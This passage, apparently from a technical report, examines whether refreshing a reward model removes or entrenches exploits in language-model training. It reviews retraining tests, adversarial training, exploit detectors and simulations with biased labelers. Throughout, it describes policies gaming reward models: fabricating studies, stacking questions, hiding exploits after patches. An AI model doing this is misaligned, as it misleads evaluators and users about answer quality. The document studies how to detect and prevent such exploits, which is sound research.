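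Raising n increases KL divergence slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. The first-round collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning came beyond about 200 nats. These figures aren't directly comparable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. Reward is a better common scale, because the relationship between the reward model's score and true quality looked similar for both. Even so, a clean best-of-64 result is weak evidence of what a policy might find after thousands of updates.

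### The retraining test by Baldo and colleagues

The closest published example of a full retraining test is the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues. They trained their original reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to a simulated patient for ten turns and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6. With that reward model as the only reward, the policy's benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while its reward kept rising.

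In a separate run, a language model identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to reward. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs aimed at these habits left its test accuracy almost unchanged, and the next policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell.

The researchers then listed 15 habits found with the retrained model and described them as mostly different from the original 20. The full descriptions in their appendix overlap more than that suggests:

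| Relation to the original list | Habits found with the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Essentially the same (6 entries) | Asking several questions at once (two entries); restating the patient's words before a question (two entries); offering a menu of possible answers; explaining the clinical rationale at length |
| Similar (4 entries) | Interpreting beyond what the patient said; putting an interpretation before a question; elaborating hypothetical scenarios; prescribing detailed actions |
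| New (5 entries) | One-word or fragmentary replies; generic sign-offs; praising the patient's insight as "useful"; asking how an activity went before the patient has tried it; abstract questions |

Others might sort the middle row differently, but "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title in both lists, so some exploits seem to have been replaced while others survived. The very short replies may be an overcorrection. Many of the original habits made replies longer, so the new pairs could have taught the reward model to favour brevity even where a reply needs some warmth.

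The lists also can't show how much each habit changed. Both come from runs in which the researchers penalised habits as they found them, which would push a policy towards others. The paper doesn't report how often the policy trained on the new reward model alone used the original 20 habits, or the new model's gold-preference rate on separate exploit pairs. The old habits could have become much rarer, or the retraining might have barely affected them.

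### How far the result generalises

In this experiment, an AI judge decided which replies showed a habit, and the preferred replies also had to score in the old reward model's top quarter. In an ordinary refresh, psychologists or other labelers would have compared the new pairs. New labels from careful experts might have produced a better reward model, so the result doesn't show that retraining in general can't work.

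The quality measure also depends on AI, since one model, GLM 5.2, proposed the habits, played the patients and judged the conversations. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rejudge the conversations from the original runs, and their scores also showed a fall in quality. Averaged over the checkpoints from step 150 on, the score was below its peak by 0.30 points with GLM 5.2, 0.26 with Kimi-K3 and 0.50 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers report no such check for the runs with the retrained reward model, and no human ratings for either set of runs.

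About half of the fall in the original run came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. The score on that scale dropped by 0.77 points, while clinical accuracy dropped by 0.12. A policy can lose points on this scale by repeating itself. For fabricated evidence, the independent measure would have to check sources, because a benchmark like this could miss a policy whose fabrications had become more fluent.

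The researchers tested retraining only in counselling, with a private dataset and reward model, and they mention no repeat runs with other seeds. They also didn't retrain from a checkpoint that already had the habits. The result is a good reason not to treat unchanged accuracy and a list of corrected exploits as proof of success, but one experiment can't establish how often a refresh leads to new exploits.

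### Evidence that adversarial training helps

Other researchers have had more success by attacking the reward model before a policy trains on it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an adversarial policy to find answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. When an answer beats the target model's average score for ordinary answers, the adversary earns

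R₁(answer) − λR₂(answer),

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ the score from the other model, and λ is usually above 1. Otherwise it earns a lower reward that pushes it to raise R₁. The attack exposed strange preferences in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to long answers with gibberish in the middle. Human judges agreed that the attack had found a genuine mistake in 79–100% of sampled pairs, depending on the reward model.

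The researchers then added around 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with a preferred ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed above their starting quality for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. The score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, rose only from 83.29 to 83.99. As in the counselling experiment, accuracy hardly changed, but here robustness clearly improved.

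The preferred answers here also came from those that the old reward model scored above average. That kind of selection alone can't make retraining fail, though the counselling experiment's top-quarter rule was stricter. The type of exploit more likely explains the different results. Gibberish is plainly worse than an ordinary answer, whereas asking two questions at once is sometimes fine. The studies also measured different things. Bukharin and colleagues showed that exploitation came later, while Baldo and colleagues asked whether it returned at all, and retraining could delay exploitation without ending it.

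Performance peaked at around 1,000 adversarial examples and got worse with more, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a different search method, which uses the reward model's own scores to generate answers it misjudges. Adding these answers to the training data made the reward model more robust on two preference datasets without reducing the quality of its rewards.

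Bukharin and colleagues' method has a serious weakness for detecting entrenchment because it looks for answers on which two reward models disagree. If both models learned from labelers who accept invented studies, both will score answers citing those studies highly, and the search will miss them. The researchers acknowledge that the method misses errors shared by all the reward models. A second model trained on trusted labels would help, but only if those labels cover the exploit.

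Repeated patching has had mixed results in research on other kinds of reward. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender on agent benchmarks. Where the original design was good, three rounds brought the rate of successful exploits close to zero. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a solution. On one maths benchmark, repair removed every exploit the researchers had detected, so repeating the old attack would have made the repair look complete. But in their tests, a fresh attack adapted to the repaired model could still gain some undeserved reward.

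Patching can also make an exploit subtler. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated institutions whose rules the researchers kept amending to close loopholes. Over 100 rounds, the models continued to find new ones. Many amendments banned an exploit's visible wording but left its mechanism intact, so later outputs often used the same trick less obviously. Similarly, if a policy stops inventing studies and starts inventing unnamed "internal analyses", developers should count the new behavior as the old exploit.

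Partial repairs can still be worthwhile. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model attack and then repair the scoring rubrics for AI-generated medical tasks, for at most two rounds. They kept every task, even when the attacker could still beat its rubric. Adding the attacker to an otherwise similar training loop raised the policy's score by 2.7 points on a benchmark written by physicians.

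### Finding exploits that nobody has described

The simplest way to find a new exploit is to read the highest-scoring answers from late in a run beside the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. Comparing word frequencies also helps. In the creative writing experiment by Baldo and colleagues, almost every story from the final policy contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. A word-frequency comparison could find both patterns without a list of words to search for, but it would probably miss invented studies, which all have different names.

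An AI reader can look for broader patterns. Every five training steps, Baldo and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 32 answers, two from each of 16 prompts, and marked whether the reward model had scored each one above or below its group's average. GLM 5.2 looked for flaws in the higher-scoring answers and had to find each flaw under at least two prompts. Another pass removed duplicates of known flaws. Over 90% of answers from the final policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 flaws found this way, and the average answer showed more than four.

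Samples this small catch common exploits but miss rare ones. If an exploit appears independently in 5% of answers, it will turn up under two or more of the 16 prompts in about 47% of samples. If it appears in 1% of answers, that figure falls to 4%. Repeated sampling helps, but the reader must also recognise the flaw. Without access to the literature, it may mistake a fluent invented study for a strength. Developers should give the reader a search tool, or have experts check the sources in a sample of the answers with the largest gains in reward.

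Automated detectors perform well on familiar exploits. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six language models on 5,021 labelled examples from six datasets. The best overall rated a random exploiting answer more suspicious than a random clean one 96% of the time. The four strongest models with complete results were 90–95% accurate on answers that game the evaluator through style. However, the strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on the other data. They also wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of clean answers, depending on the model.

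As in an expert audit, false alarms matter more when the exploit is rare. If 2% of answers use an exploit, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3.5% of clean answers, about two thirds of its flags will be false alarms. The benchmark's examples also come from known types of exploit, so its accuracy figures may not apply to a new type. Detectors are more useful for choosing which outputs people should read than for estimating the exploit rate directly.

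AI judges can also miss exploits that people recognise. For one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, but Llama 405B agreed on only 24%. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the AI judge preferred the better answer in both presentation orders. The researchers also warn that adversarial answers may fool the AI judge.

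### What the runs cost

Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy in about 12 hours on 16 A100 processors, or 192 GPU-hours. A retraining test with two reward models, two starting points and three seeds needs 12 such runs, or about 2,300 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the test would cost around $4,600, well below the $16,000 estimated earlier for an expert audit of 600 outputs. With eight seeds, it would cost about $12,300. Larger models and longer training raise the cost steeply, and none of these figures includes checking the quality of the outputs.

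Two rounds of adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary reward model and policy training. Smaller experiments can need much less compute. Lyu and colleagues' runs averaged 4.8 hours on a single GPU, and their whole study took about 242 GPU-hours.

A smaller policy can serve as a first screen. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with a very similar gap between reward and true quality. However, a small policy may be unable to write a fabrication good enough to earn a high score, so even if it finds no exploit, a larger policy might.

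Developers can also save compute by running the least compute-intensive tests first. They can start with exploit pairs and best-of-n selection, then train one policy from each starting point. If the old exploit grows under the refreshed reward model in either run, the refresh needs more work and they can stop testing. Running more seeds is useful mainly when the first runs look clean.

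## Rehearsing the refresh with a synthetic gold reward

Training a policy against a refreshed reward model shows what the policy learns to do, but judging its answers still takes experts or another expensive source of judgments. A simulation avoids this expense by replacing the labelers with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treating its scores as the truth. Developers can rehearse a refresh this way before paying for labels. However, the published simulations leave out the kind of labeler error that entrenches exploits.

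### Gold and proxy

Gao and colleagues designed the set-up to study overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and their 6-billion-parameter gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

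The policy trained against a proxy, while the gold model scored the same answers without affecting training. The proxy score climbed, while the gold score rose and then fell. Finding that turning point in a real training run would take new human labels at every checkpoint, but here it took only computing time.

Anyone copying the set-up needs at least about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

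### What a refresh should gain

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to each proxy's results. (This β is not the optimisation pressure from earlier.) The αd term is the initial gain, and the other term gradually cancels it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). In their runs α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell as proxies grew, so larger proxies tolerated more training.

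To see what refreshes add, divide the same distance into k rounds with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the k rounds together give

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. Since the initial reward model counts as the first round, k rounds involve k − 1 refreshes.

With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10 (100 nats), the gold score without a refresh is 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 2.30) = 3.1, almost exactly the peak. With four rounds, it is 3.1 + 0.3 × 10 × ln 4, or about 7.3. The second round adds 2.1 points, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.9, so each refresh gains less than the one before.

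The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The second has some support, because without a KL penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds. They also expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, so a developer can't keep gaining by refreshing ever more often.

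Refreshing increases the score only through β. Gao and colleagues link β to answers unlike the proxy's training data, and a lower α to noise in the proxy. Neither term covers labeler mistakes, because the labeler's scores define quality in this simulation.

### Four rounds of refreshing

Wolf and colleagues ran the repeated refreshes that Gao and colleagues had only analysed. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million, though they repeated some experiments at 160 million. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on the labels, and trained the policy against that reward model. They ran nearly every method with eight seeds.

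They compared three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward models to use | The latest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; the average and lowest scores improved most at 160 million |
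| Where the policy starts | The latest policy, a blend of earlier and later weights, or the original policy | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

Pooling probably worked best because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest round's. The fixed-size sample also drew on answers from several policies, but it did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so variety without more data helped little. But training the reward model on the pooled set takes more compute every round.

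With pooled data and a restarted policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. The shrinking gains resemble the logarithm in the formula, but this isn't a test of the formula, because the policy restarts each round and so doesn't accumulate distance.

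The policies that continued from the previous round did worst because they could not recover from repeated overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues suspect that, given more rounds, blending earlier and later weights could match restarting. Blending improved considerably with the larger reward model.

### A gap that the average hides

Average scores can agree while the highest scores differ, and training depends heavily on the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. They rescaled each to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

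MMD² = average similarity between pairs of proxy scores + average similarity between pairs of gold scores − 2 × average similarity between a proxy score and a gold score.

Similarity here is near one when two scores are close and near zero when they are far apart. If the distributions match, the terms cancel. In every round, the discrepancy fell and then rose at high KL divergence, most sharply in the first round. Some mismatch therefore remained even in later rounds, where the average scores were close.

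However, the measure can miss an exploit entirely because it compares the two sets of scores regardless of which answers received them. Suppose the gold model always scores the sound answer higher, but a proxy swaps the gold scores within every exploit pair, so each fabricated answer gets its sound counterpart's score. The two distributions are then identical and the discrepancy is about zero, but the gold-preference rate is 0%. A developer running a simulation should therefore measure exploit pairs as well.

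### Why these refreshes could not entrench an exploit

In every round that Wolf and colleagues ran, the gold model supplied the new labels, so they were correct by definition, however strange the policy's answers had become. A refresh could still fail because there was too little data or the proxy was too small, but not because a label favored the answer that the gold model scored lower.

The simulation therefore covers exploits that only the reward model overrates, not exploits that the labelers approve. Its encouraging results can't show whether a real refresh would entrench an exploit that fools the labelers.

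Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Their example of this mismatch is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The omission also affects how to interpret a refresh that changes nothing. Wolf and colleagues discuss "performatively stable" reward models. If a policy trains against one of these, and a new reward model then trains on labels for that policy's answers, the new reward model is the same as the old one. In their simulation, stability would be a good sign because the labels are correct. With biased labelers, a reward model with an entrenched exploit can be just as stable. It rewards fabrication, the policy learns to fabricate, the labelers approve the fabricated answers, and retraining produces the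 same scores.

### Random noise is a different problem

Some simulations include wrong labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The experiments used the gold model from AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and up to 46,000 comparisons.

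They then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and combined their scores. One method gives each answer the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracts a penalty when the five disagree. With best-of-n sampling, combining the models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but averaging the five scores didn't when the labels were noisy.

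Random flips can make a reward model worse, but they can't make labelers prefer an exploit. If a share p of labelers would prefer the fabricated answer and a share ε of labels are flipped, the observed share is

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p, so most labels still favour the same answer. If the gold model always prefers the sound answer, flipping 25% of labels leaves 25% favouring fabrication, and the ideal score gap (fabricated minus sound) is ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. The sound answer still ranks higher, and more labels move the reward model closer to this correct ranking.

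Bias shared by labelers can do more damage than random flips, with far fewer errors. Suppose 5% of comparisons are exploit pairs, labelers choose fabrication in 65% of them, and every other label is right. Only 3.25% of all labels are wrong, against 25% with random flips. But the wrong labels are all in the exploit pairs, where they outnumber the correct ones and reverse the ranking, so the ideal gap is +0.62.

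Combining reward models would probably not help with a bias they share. Coste and colleagues trained their five models on the same data, so all five would learn the same bias. The lowest score would still be too high, and there would be little disagreement to penalise.

Other simulations add errors that don't consistently favour one kind of answer either:

- *AlpacaFarm* also flips 25% of labels at random, the lowest of the non-zero rates it tried that produced overoptimisation.
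- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) flips 15%, which lowered the gold score for every training method it tested.
- *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes mistakes likelier when two answers have similar gold scores. This is more realistic, but the better answer still wins more than half the time.
- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes what it calls "systematic shift noise" in graded labels, but the shift is equally likely to go up or down.

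*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models will learn a bias that points in one direction, depends on the prompt and affects many raters at once. It bases this mainly on theory and on research into other kinds of machine learning. Directional errors do their full damage only if the policy can exploit them. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, systematic errors that a policy could not turn into reward behaved much like noise.

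### Experiments with a consistent error in the labels

No published experiment appears to combine a gold reward model, a labeler with a known bias and a series of refreshes, though a few cover part of this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers replaced correct answers in maths training data with mistakes typical of the model being trained. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The experiment shows the harm from consistent errors, but it had no reward model.

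The closest experiment with refreshes is in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers for each prompt became a training pair.

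When two answers differed in little else, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the keyword appeared in better answers, so 41% of the training pairs had it only in the preferred answer, and 0.12% had it only in the rejected one. Human labels collected in the same way had a similar imbalance. The resulting reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, and policy training raised the keyword's frequency from 19% to 100%.

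Hahm and colleagues then refreshed the reward model four times. For each refresh, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and restarted the policy from its initial version. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread about as fast as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

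The delay occurred because the policy that supplied the new answers used the keyword almost every time, so in most new pairs both answers contained it. Such pairs carry no information about whether the keyword is good or bad. They only diluted the original data, which still made up a third of the pool in the fifth round.

The same thing could happen in an ordinary refresh, even with perfect labelers. If a policy fabricates in a fraction q of its answers and two answers to a prompt are independent, the chance that exactly one contains a fabrication, which makes the pair informative, is 2q(1 − q). At a fabrication rate of 60%, 48% of pairs are informative. At 99.9%, only 0.2% are, or 20 pairs in 10,000. Developers can avoid this by pairing the current policy's answers with answers from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.

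The labels correctly identified the better answers, so strictly speaking this wasn't entrenchment by mistaken labelers. Hahm and colleagues also scored answers with four public reward models that preferred keyword-free text in matched pairs. Best-of-n selection still made the keyword more common, because the answers containing it were better in other ways. A reward model can therefore do well on exploit pairs while the exploit keeps spreading. Hahm and colleagues built this link between quality and the keyword into their policy and leave open whether such a link would arise in ordinary training.

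### A proposal with three layers

The missing experiment could separate true quality from the labeler's judgments by using a gold model that defines quality, a biased labeler that supplies the training labels, and a proxy that learns from those labels. This is a proposal, not a published method.

The exploit has to be something that a program can detect. For fabricated evidence, the developer could give the policy a fixed list of studies and count any citation outside the list as invented. Let g be an existing reward model's score for an answer, and let e be 1 if the answer uses the exploit and 0 otherwise. Then

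gold score = g − 1.0 × e,

labeler's score = gold score + b × e,

where b is the bonus that the labeler mistakenly gives the exploit. The developer draws each label at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeler's scores. On an exploit pair whose answers have the same g, the labeler prefers the exploit with probability σ(b − 1). The table gives the ideal score gap for several values of b. It also gives the exploit rates that would follow if the starting policy used the exploit in 10% of its answers.

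| Labeler's bonus b | Labels favouring the exploit | Ideal score gap | Exploit rate at pressure 1 | Exploit rate at pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −1.0 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | −0.5 | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.6 | 65% | +0.6 | 17% | 69% |
| 3.0 | 88% | +2.0 | 45% | over 99.9% |

The refresh should correct the exploit if b is below 1 and entrench it if b is above 1, since the labeler's bonus exactly cancels the gold penalty at b = 1. To rehearse the running example, the developer can label the first round with b = 3, which gives the old reward model its gap of 2.0, and train a policy against that model until the exploit is common. The developer then copies the experiment and uses a different b for the new labels in each copy. With b = 1.6, the gap should fall from 2.0 to 0.6, so the exploit should still earn extra reward.

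Drawing the labels at random lets the simulation produce the partial preferences that real labelers show. Gao and colleagues instead had their gold model always choose the higher-scoring answer, because random draws gave noisier results. Under that rule, a labeler with a bonus of 0.9 would never choose the exploit in these pairs, and one with a bonus of 1.1 always would.

The branch with b = 0 is an essential control because if the exploit spreads there, the labeler's bias can't be the cause. The policy may instead be using the exploit mainly in its better answers, as in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

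The developer also needs to track the exploit rate separately from the average gold score. At b = 1.6 and a pressure of 5, the exploit rate rises from 10% to 69%, which lowers the average gold score by 0.59 points. If the answers improve by one point in other ways, the average still rises by 0.41, and the refresh looks successful.

### What could move the threshold

Pooling old and new labels changes the result. Suppose the old labels came from a labeler with b = 3, and each refresh adds as many exploit pairs as the old set contained. After one refresh, the pooled labels favour the sound answer only if the new labeler's b is below −1, so the new labeler must penalise the exploit more heavily than the gold model does. After three refreshes with the same new labeler, b must still be below about 0.5. Wolf and colleagues' advice to pool everything makes sense when all the labels are equally trustworthy.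 If a developer has replaced careless labelers with careful ones, keeping the old labels could undo much of the benefit.

Uneven scores can also lower the threshold. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a group's lower average. If the proxy's scores for exploiting and sound answers each follow a normal distribution, their result implies that the exploit spreads when

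b > 1 − ½ × pressure × (variance among exploiting answers − variance among sound answers).

The threshold falls from 1 to 0.5 when the pressure is 5 and the variance difference is 0.2. At that threshold, a labeler who prefers the sound answer 60% of the time could still entrench the exploit, because some fabrications would score exceptionally well.

Chance affects results most near the threshold. With about 480 informative pairs (48% of a round of 1,000 comparisons), the 95% margin on the score gap is about ±0.18. Runs with b at 0.9 and 1.1 could easily give reversed results, so it makes sense to test widely spaced values first.

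The rehearsal would be fairly cheap at the scale of Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for gold scoring, for a total of roughly 13 hours per round. One shared first round and five branches would take about 80 hours per seed, so eight seeds would take around 640 GPU-hours and cost about $1,300 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier.

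### From the simulation to real training

The models in these simulations are small. A policy with 410 million parameters can learn to add a citation in a fixed format, but it probably can't invent a study that would mislead an expert. Gao and colleagues did not expect their own models to be able to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warn that their formula may fail for models that can. A rehearsal can therefore show how a known bias passes from the labels to the policy, but not how cleverly a stronger policy would exploit it.

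The gold model has flaws too. AlpacaFarm's was trained on human preferences, so if those people preferred suspiciously exact percentages, it may score them higher. More fabrication would then appear as better quality in the simulation. Adding an explicit penalty for one detectable exploit fixes this only for that exploit. The developer should first check that the penalty is large enough for the complete gold score to rank sound answers higher in nearly all exploit pairs.

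Gold and proxy models may also share errors. Both are language models trained on similar text, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlations between reward models could keep the synthetic results from transferring to real settings. Imitating another neural network may also be easier for a proxy than learning what people want, which would make refreshes look more effective in simulation than in practice. Having people judge some of the final answers helps detect this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports such a check for ordinary PPO training. Human ratings had improved by step 79 but fallen severely by step 158, while the proxy's score kept increasing. This check didn't involve a refresh, but it shows that overoptimisation isn't just an artefact of gold models.

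Real labelers won't have a single fixed b. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts are more likely to reward agreement with their own mistakes. A simulation can model this variation by varying b across prompts. If b is 0.2 on half of them and 1.6 on the rest, the average is 0.9, but the refresh entrenches the exploit on half the prompts.

The human study of misleading answers suggests that labelers' bias can also grow as the policy becomes more convincing. Developers can estimate b for the current policy by showing exploit pairs to the labelers who will supply the new data. If a share p of them prefers the exploit, the matching value is b = 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)). Developers can then start a simulation at this value and raise it in each round to see how many refreshes could pass before the new labels start to favour the exploit.

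## Weighing the checks and reaching a verdict

The six checks cover different parts of the process, so a refresh can pass one and fail another. Each check is also prone to its own kind of error.

| Check | What it observes | What drives its cost | What it cannot see | False verdict it tends to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit pairs | Which of two near-identical answers the reward model scores higher | Expert time to write and check pairs | Exploits nobody has described | Removed, when the policy has moved to another exploit |
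| Expert audit | What each policy writes | Expert hours, again for every new policy | Rare prompts, and fabrications that fool experts | Removed, when fabrications have become more convincing |
| Program-verified tasks | Whether reward and correctness rise together | Building and repairing tasks | Most open-ended answers | Removed, when the exploit survives only in open-ended answers |
| False acceptance rate | How often evaluators accept each policy's wrong answers | Trusted verdicts for every new policy | What the reward model learned from the labels | Entrenched, when the policy has only stopped making easy mistakes |
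| Retraining a policy | What a policy learns to do for reward | Compute, multiplied by the number of seeds | Exploits that appear only with longer training | Removed, when the run was too short |
| Synthetic rehearsal | How a known labeler bias reaches the policy | Compute | Biases that nobody put into the simulation | Removed, when the gold labels are more reliable than the real ones |

Five of the six checks tend to err towards "removed", often for the same reason. If an invented study is fluent enough to fool the auditors, the exploit pairs they wrote may include nothing like it, and they may also count it as good evidence when they judge the retrained policy. Passing several checks is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it seems. A clear failure is more conclusive. If the reward model scores fabricated answers higher on most exploit pairs, training still rewards fabrication, whatever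 the other checks show.

### Which checks to run first

Since one clear failure is enough to reject a refresh, developers save money by starting with checks that are cheap and likely to fail a bad one. Suppose two checks cost c₁ and c₂ and reject the refresh with probabilities r₁ and r₂. Running the first check first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ on average, because the developer pays for the second only if the first passes. The reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. The first order is cheaper when

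c₁/r₁ < c₂/r₂.

For example, 200 exploit pairs cost $6,000 if each takes an hour of expert time at $30. The expert audit priced earlier costs $16,000. If 40% of refreshes would fail the test on the pairs and 50% would fail the audit, starting with the pairs costs $15,600 on average and starting with the audit costs $19,000.

For a developer with a small budget, the first step is to look at the refresh data. If a policy fabricates in 22% of its answers, about 34% of comparisons between two of its answers contain exactly one fabricated answer, or roughly 340 in a round of 1,000. A program can find these comparisons by looking up the cited titles, and the developer can then count how often the fabricated answer won. The two answers also differ in other ways, so the count is only a rough guide to what labelers think of fabrication. But if the fabricated answer usually won, the developer has a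 warning before training the new reward model.

The next checks are 100 exploit pairs ($3,000) and best-of-n selection with both reward models, which costs very little. If the refresh passes, one training run from each starting point adds about $770 at the prices assumed earlier. Finally, experts can audit 100 outputs from the old policy and 100 from the retrained one for about $5,350, which brings the total to around $9,000. An audit this small can confirm a fall in the exploit rate from 22% to 3%, where the margin of error is 9 points either way, but not a 6-point gain in correctness, where the margin is 14 points. Developers who already have suitable verifiable tasks should use those to measure correctness.

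With a larger budget, a developer can start the checks before buying any labels. Experts and the labelers judge the same 300 outputs from the current policy, which gives the false acceptance rate. The developer also shows the labelers some exploit pairs and uses their preferences to set the bias in a synthetic rehearsal. If the rehearsal predicts entrenchment, the developer should change the labelers or their tools first. After the refresh, the developer checks 200 exploit pairs, does the 12 training runs described earlier, and then completes the audit with 300 outputs from a retrained policy. This comes to about $31,000, not counting any new verifiable tasks.

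The small budget leaves out the rehearsal, which predicts what a refresh will do, because testing the refreshed model directly is more informative once it exists.

### One refresh, three endings

Consider an invented case in which a policy fabricates evidence in 22% of its answers. The developer refreshes the reward model and trains a new policy against it. Evaluators accept 92% of right answers throughout. Three possible results are:

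| | Gold-preference rate | Exploit rate | Verified correctness | False acceptance rate | Labeler approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh | 38% | 22% | 51% | 31% | 62% |
| Ending A: entrenched | 44% | 21% | 51% | 46% | 69% |
| Ending B: replaced | 91% | 3% | 50% | 40% | 66% |
| Ending C: removed | 91% | 3% | 57% | 29% | 65% |

Approval rises in every ending, and it rises least in the only one where the answers became more accurate. To see why, split approval into two parts. If q is the share of answers that are right, s the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and f the false acceptance rate, then

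approval = qs + (1 − q)f.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 51% × 92% = 46.9% | 49% × 31% = 15.2% | 62% | 24% |
| Ending A | 51% × 92% = 46.9% | 49% × 46% = 22.5% | 69% | 32% |
| Ending B | 50% × 92% = 46.0% | 50% × 40% = 20.0% | 66% | 30% |
| Ending C | 57% × 92% = 52.4% | 43% × 29% = 12.5% | 65% | 19% |

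In ending A, the whole increase comes from wrong answers that evaluators now accept. In ending C, right answers add 5.5 points and wrong answers subtract 2.7, which partly hides the improvement in accuracy. Ranking the endings by the last column reverses their order by approval.

Correcting approval with the error rates measured before the refresh would still put the endings in the wrong order. The Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate correctness at 63% in ending A, 57% in B and 56% in C.

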